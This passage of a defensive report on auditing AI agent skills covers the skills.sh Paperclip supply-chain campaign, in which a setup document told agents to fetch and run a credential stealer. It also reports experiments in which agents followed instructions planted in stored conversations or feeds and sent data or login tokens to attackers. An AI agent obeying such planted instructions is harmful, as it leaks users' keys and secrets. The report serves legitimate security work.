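The reasoning should be in separate steps, so that anyone who disagrees can identify the step they dispute. For the malicious invoice skill, the reasoning would cite the address in the script and the address in the accounting service's documentation.

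The record must distinguish a check that found nothing from a check that didn't run. Gandhi and colleagues excluded 34 skills from their model's review because the instructions were too long. Their scanner reports such reviews as skipped or incomplete so that they aren't mistaken for clean results.

ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) is a short public record of a skill's audit. It gives a verdict of "benign" with high confidence, and includes the reviewing model's name, the date, a summary and advice to the user. That helps someone decide whether to install the skill, but a second auditor would also need the lines of the skill that the summary is based on.

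A recorded hash protects users only if the installer checks it. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), an April security advisory, reports that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing this check. The installer should also reject files that aren't in the record, because adding a file doesn't change the hashes of the others.

### The skills.sh campaign

An audit covers only the files as they were when the auditor read them. On skills.sh, those files can change while the skill's name and install count stay the same. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign that exploited this in the summer of 2026.

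On 2 July an attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July the skills.sh registry was recording installs of the copied skills, which were still identical to the legitimate ones. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. That same day, the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list. They stayed available until 2 August, when Vercel, which owns the registry, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

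By then the install counters for the whole family of skills totalled more than 1.7 million. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller. The registry counts installs, not people. Several counters stood near 300,000, so if users usually installed the family together, the total may count each installation about six times. Some installs also came before 11 July, and a later copy did harm only if an agent followed the setup instructions or ran the attacker's version of Paperclip.

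The attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI, and defenders spotted both within two hours. The malicious skills were available for three weeks.

An auditor who read the skill files on 5 July would have correctly found nothing harmful. Checking the publisher might have raised a doubt, because the organisation was three days old and imitated the name of a real project. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found hundreds of reserved package names that were still empty. An empty package passes any check of its contents, so an approval has to apply to a particular version.

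### Pinning, updates and withdrawals

To pin a version, the user turns off automatic updates and has the installer accept only files whose hashes match the record. A copy pinned on 5 July would not have received the malicious setup document.

Pinning doesn't cover content that the package fetches later. Unit 42 describes money-radar, a ClawHub skill that gave financial advice. Each time an agent used it, the skill downloaded a list of about 60 products from an outside website and told the agent to recommend them through referral links that earned the publisher money. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing any file in the skill.

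An auditor should therefore refuse a package that fetches instructions or code at run time, unless the package specifies the exact content it will accept or someone reviews each new version of that content. Fetched data needs limits too. The money-radar list contained only product data, but it determined the advice users received. A skill that fetches an exchange rate should accept only a number within a plausible range.

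Every update needs an audit before it replaces the approved version. Comparing the two versions shows the auditor where to start, but the comparison must include every file. In the Paperclip skills, the main files described legitimate tasks, but the harmful command was in a secondary document. The auditor should then repeat the five tests on the whole package, because a new line can change the effect of an old one. Pinning delays security fixes, so someone has to watch for updates and audit the urgent ones quickly.

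Approval should also end if the package changes owner, or if the agent gets a new model, account or extension. A fixed expiry date helps with changes that nobody notices, such as a web address passing to a new owner.

When a registry withdraws a package, installed copies remain on users' machines. TechRadar notes that users of the Paperclip skills had to remove them by hand. A company therefore needs a list of which machines hold which versions. Deleting the files may not be enough. Unit 42 found that some early malicious skills on ClawHub set up scheduled tasks that remained after the skill was removed. Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious program ran, and replacing every credential it could have reached if nobody can rule out that it ran.

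### How ClawHub's process has changed

ClawHub has automated many of these steps. In February 2026, after the ClawHavoc campaign, OpenClaw announced this process for every skill:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into an archive with consistent compression and timestamps, so that the same contents produce the same hash.
2. It looks up the hash on VirusTotal.
3. If VirusTotal has no model-written analysis of the archive, ClawHub uploads it. Google's Gemini model then reads the package and summarises what it does.
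4. ClawHub approves the skill if the analysis finds it benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
5. It rescans all active skills every day.

A daily rescan can catch an old skill once VirusTotal has more information about it, but can miss changes to content that the skill fetches from elsewhere. OpenClaw warned that the process would not catch everything and invited publishers to report false alarms by email. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

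In June OpenClaw described a check that every skill must pass before publication. ClawScan now makes the decision, using results from VirusTotal, static rules and SkillSpector. SkillSpector's findings are only advisory. One skill had 173 of them, and ClawScan labelled it suspicious rather than malicious. ClawHub also began publishing a card for each skill, listing the skill's publisher, capabilities and origin.

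A September version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* added Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard to the sources and described VirusTotal's results as "telemetry" that doesn't replace ClawHub's own analysis. By late November, the document no longer listed VirusTotal, and it gives no reason for the change.

The November version separates risk level from audit status, which scanners often combine. The risk level describes how much power a skill has, while the audit status indicates how the user should respond. A skill that publishes posts can have a medium risk level and the status "Review" without being malicious. The audit is mainly semantic validation. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because AI-Infra-Guard can't yet read them.

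Publishers now have more ways to challenge a decision. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, they can download the scan results for a blocked version and upload a corrected one. ClawHub can lift a restriction after confirming a false alarm, and banned publishers can use an appeal form. The current pages describe daily checks of publishers' conduct but don't mention the daily rescans of skills, so users shouldn't rely on those rescans.

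### Extensions that are unsafe together

Two extensions can each deserve approval and still be dangerous in the same agent. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a backup skill that copies the user's keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. An attacker who places text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, could make the agent run one skill and then the other. Approving each skill separately doesn't mean the user has agreed to this transfer.

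Their scanner looks for such combinations before the user installs a new skill. It builds a graph of the new skill and those already installed:

1. It labels each skill with what it can do, such as read sensitive data, take in untrusted text or send data out.
2. It connects two skills if one writes a file or setting that the other reads, or if one calls the other by name. Further rules connect skills when one chooses what the other acts on, or makes a decision that the other relies on.
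3. A language model can propose connections that exist only through the agent's conversation.
4. Fixed rules search the graph for dangerous paths, such as one from a skill that reads sensitive data to a skill that sends data out.
5. A model checks each path. It must quote evidence that every skill passes something to the next, that the next skill uses it, and that the result goes beyond what the user authorised. A program discards any quotation that doesn't match the files.

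The researchers tested the scanner on 1,325 sets of skills, most of them from a benchmark called SCR-Bench. They compared it with SkillsGuard, another scanner, and with a language model that read each set without a graph.

| Method | Risky sets caught (of 668) | Safe sets flagged (of 657) |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 665 | 9 |
| SkillsGuard with a model, flagging "needs review" | 663 | 214 |
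| SkillsGuard, text patterns only | 551 | 71 |
| Language model without a graph | 657 | 362 |

The language model found nearly all the risky sets of skills but also flagged more than half of the safe ones. It's easy to imagine two skills doing harm together, whereas the graph method requires evidence that they would interact.

The near-perfect result may not hold elsewhere, since it comes from a single benchmark. The full scanner missed only 3 of the 668 risky sets in the main test. In a repeated test on 267 of them, it missed an average of about 12 per run, possibly because of a different model. Without any model, the fixed rules for building the graph caught only 55% of those 267 sets, with no false alarms.

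The scanner also found two dangerous pairs among the 1,587 GitHub skills. One pair combined a skill that searches the agent's past conversations with one that posts to Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in a stored conversation and let the agent run shell commands without asking. An agent using GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in 2 of 12 runs, and one using GLM-5 followed it in 7. In the other pair, a feed reader brought in an attacker's message, and a diagnostic skill then sent a login token to the attacker's server. This worked in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

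Two out of about 1.26 million possible pairs is very few, but nobody knows how many the scanner missed. The agent's permissions were also part of the problem, because an agent that can run any command may have other ways to send data out.

An auditor without such a scanner can check whether the installed extensions together read untrusted text, reach private data and send data out. If they do all three, the auditor can look for a path between them.

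### Limits to set whatever the verdict

Every check described so far misses some attacks, so even an approved extension should run under limits that it can't change.

An extension should have only the access its task needs. The invoice skill needs to read one folder and post totals, so the user can make the folder read-only and create a separate key that can't authorise payments. If the accounting service doesn't offer such a key, that is a reason to send the decision to a person.

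The sandbox or firewall should allow connections only to the services that the task requires, and log the attempts it refuses. Unit 42 recommends comparing an extension's outside connections with its documentation. A list of permitted addresses can't prevent every leak, because an agent allowed to use Slack can still send private data to the wrong person there.

Payments, deletions and messages to other people need a user approval step that the agent can't skip. Gandhi and colleagues compared eight possible replacements for the Slack skill. One didn't work with their agents, four had no required approval step, and two only instructed the agent to ask for approval, which an attacker's text could override. The last sent messages through a tool with its own permission setting, so the user could require approval for every Slack message and still let the agent run shell commands freely. Approval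 requests should show the recipient and the content, and should appear only for consequential actions, because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

The researchers tried remedies of this kind, along with replacements and corrected instructions, on 55 findings. In 47 cases, the remedy stopped the attack in all three attempts and the skill still worked. Six remedies worked only partly, and two went untested. The tests repeated known attacks, so a new variant might still succeed.

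If an auditor wrongly approved the malicious invoice skill, the network limit would block its request to the stranger's address. If that limit failed, the stranger would get a key that could post totals but not make payments.
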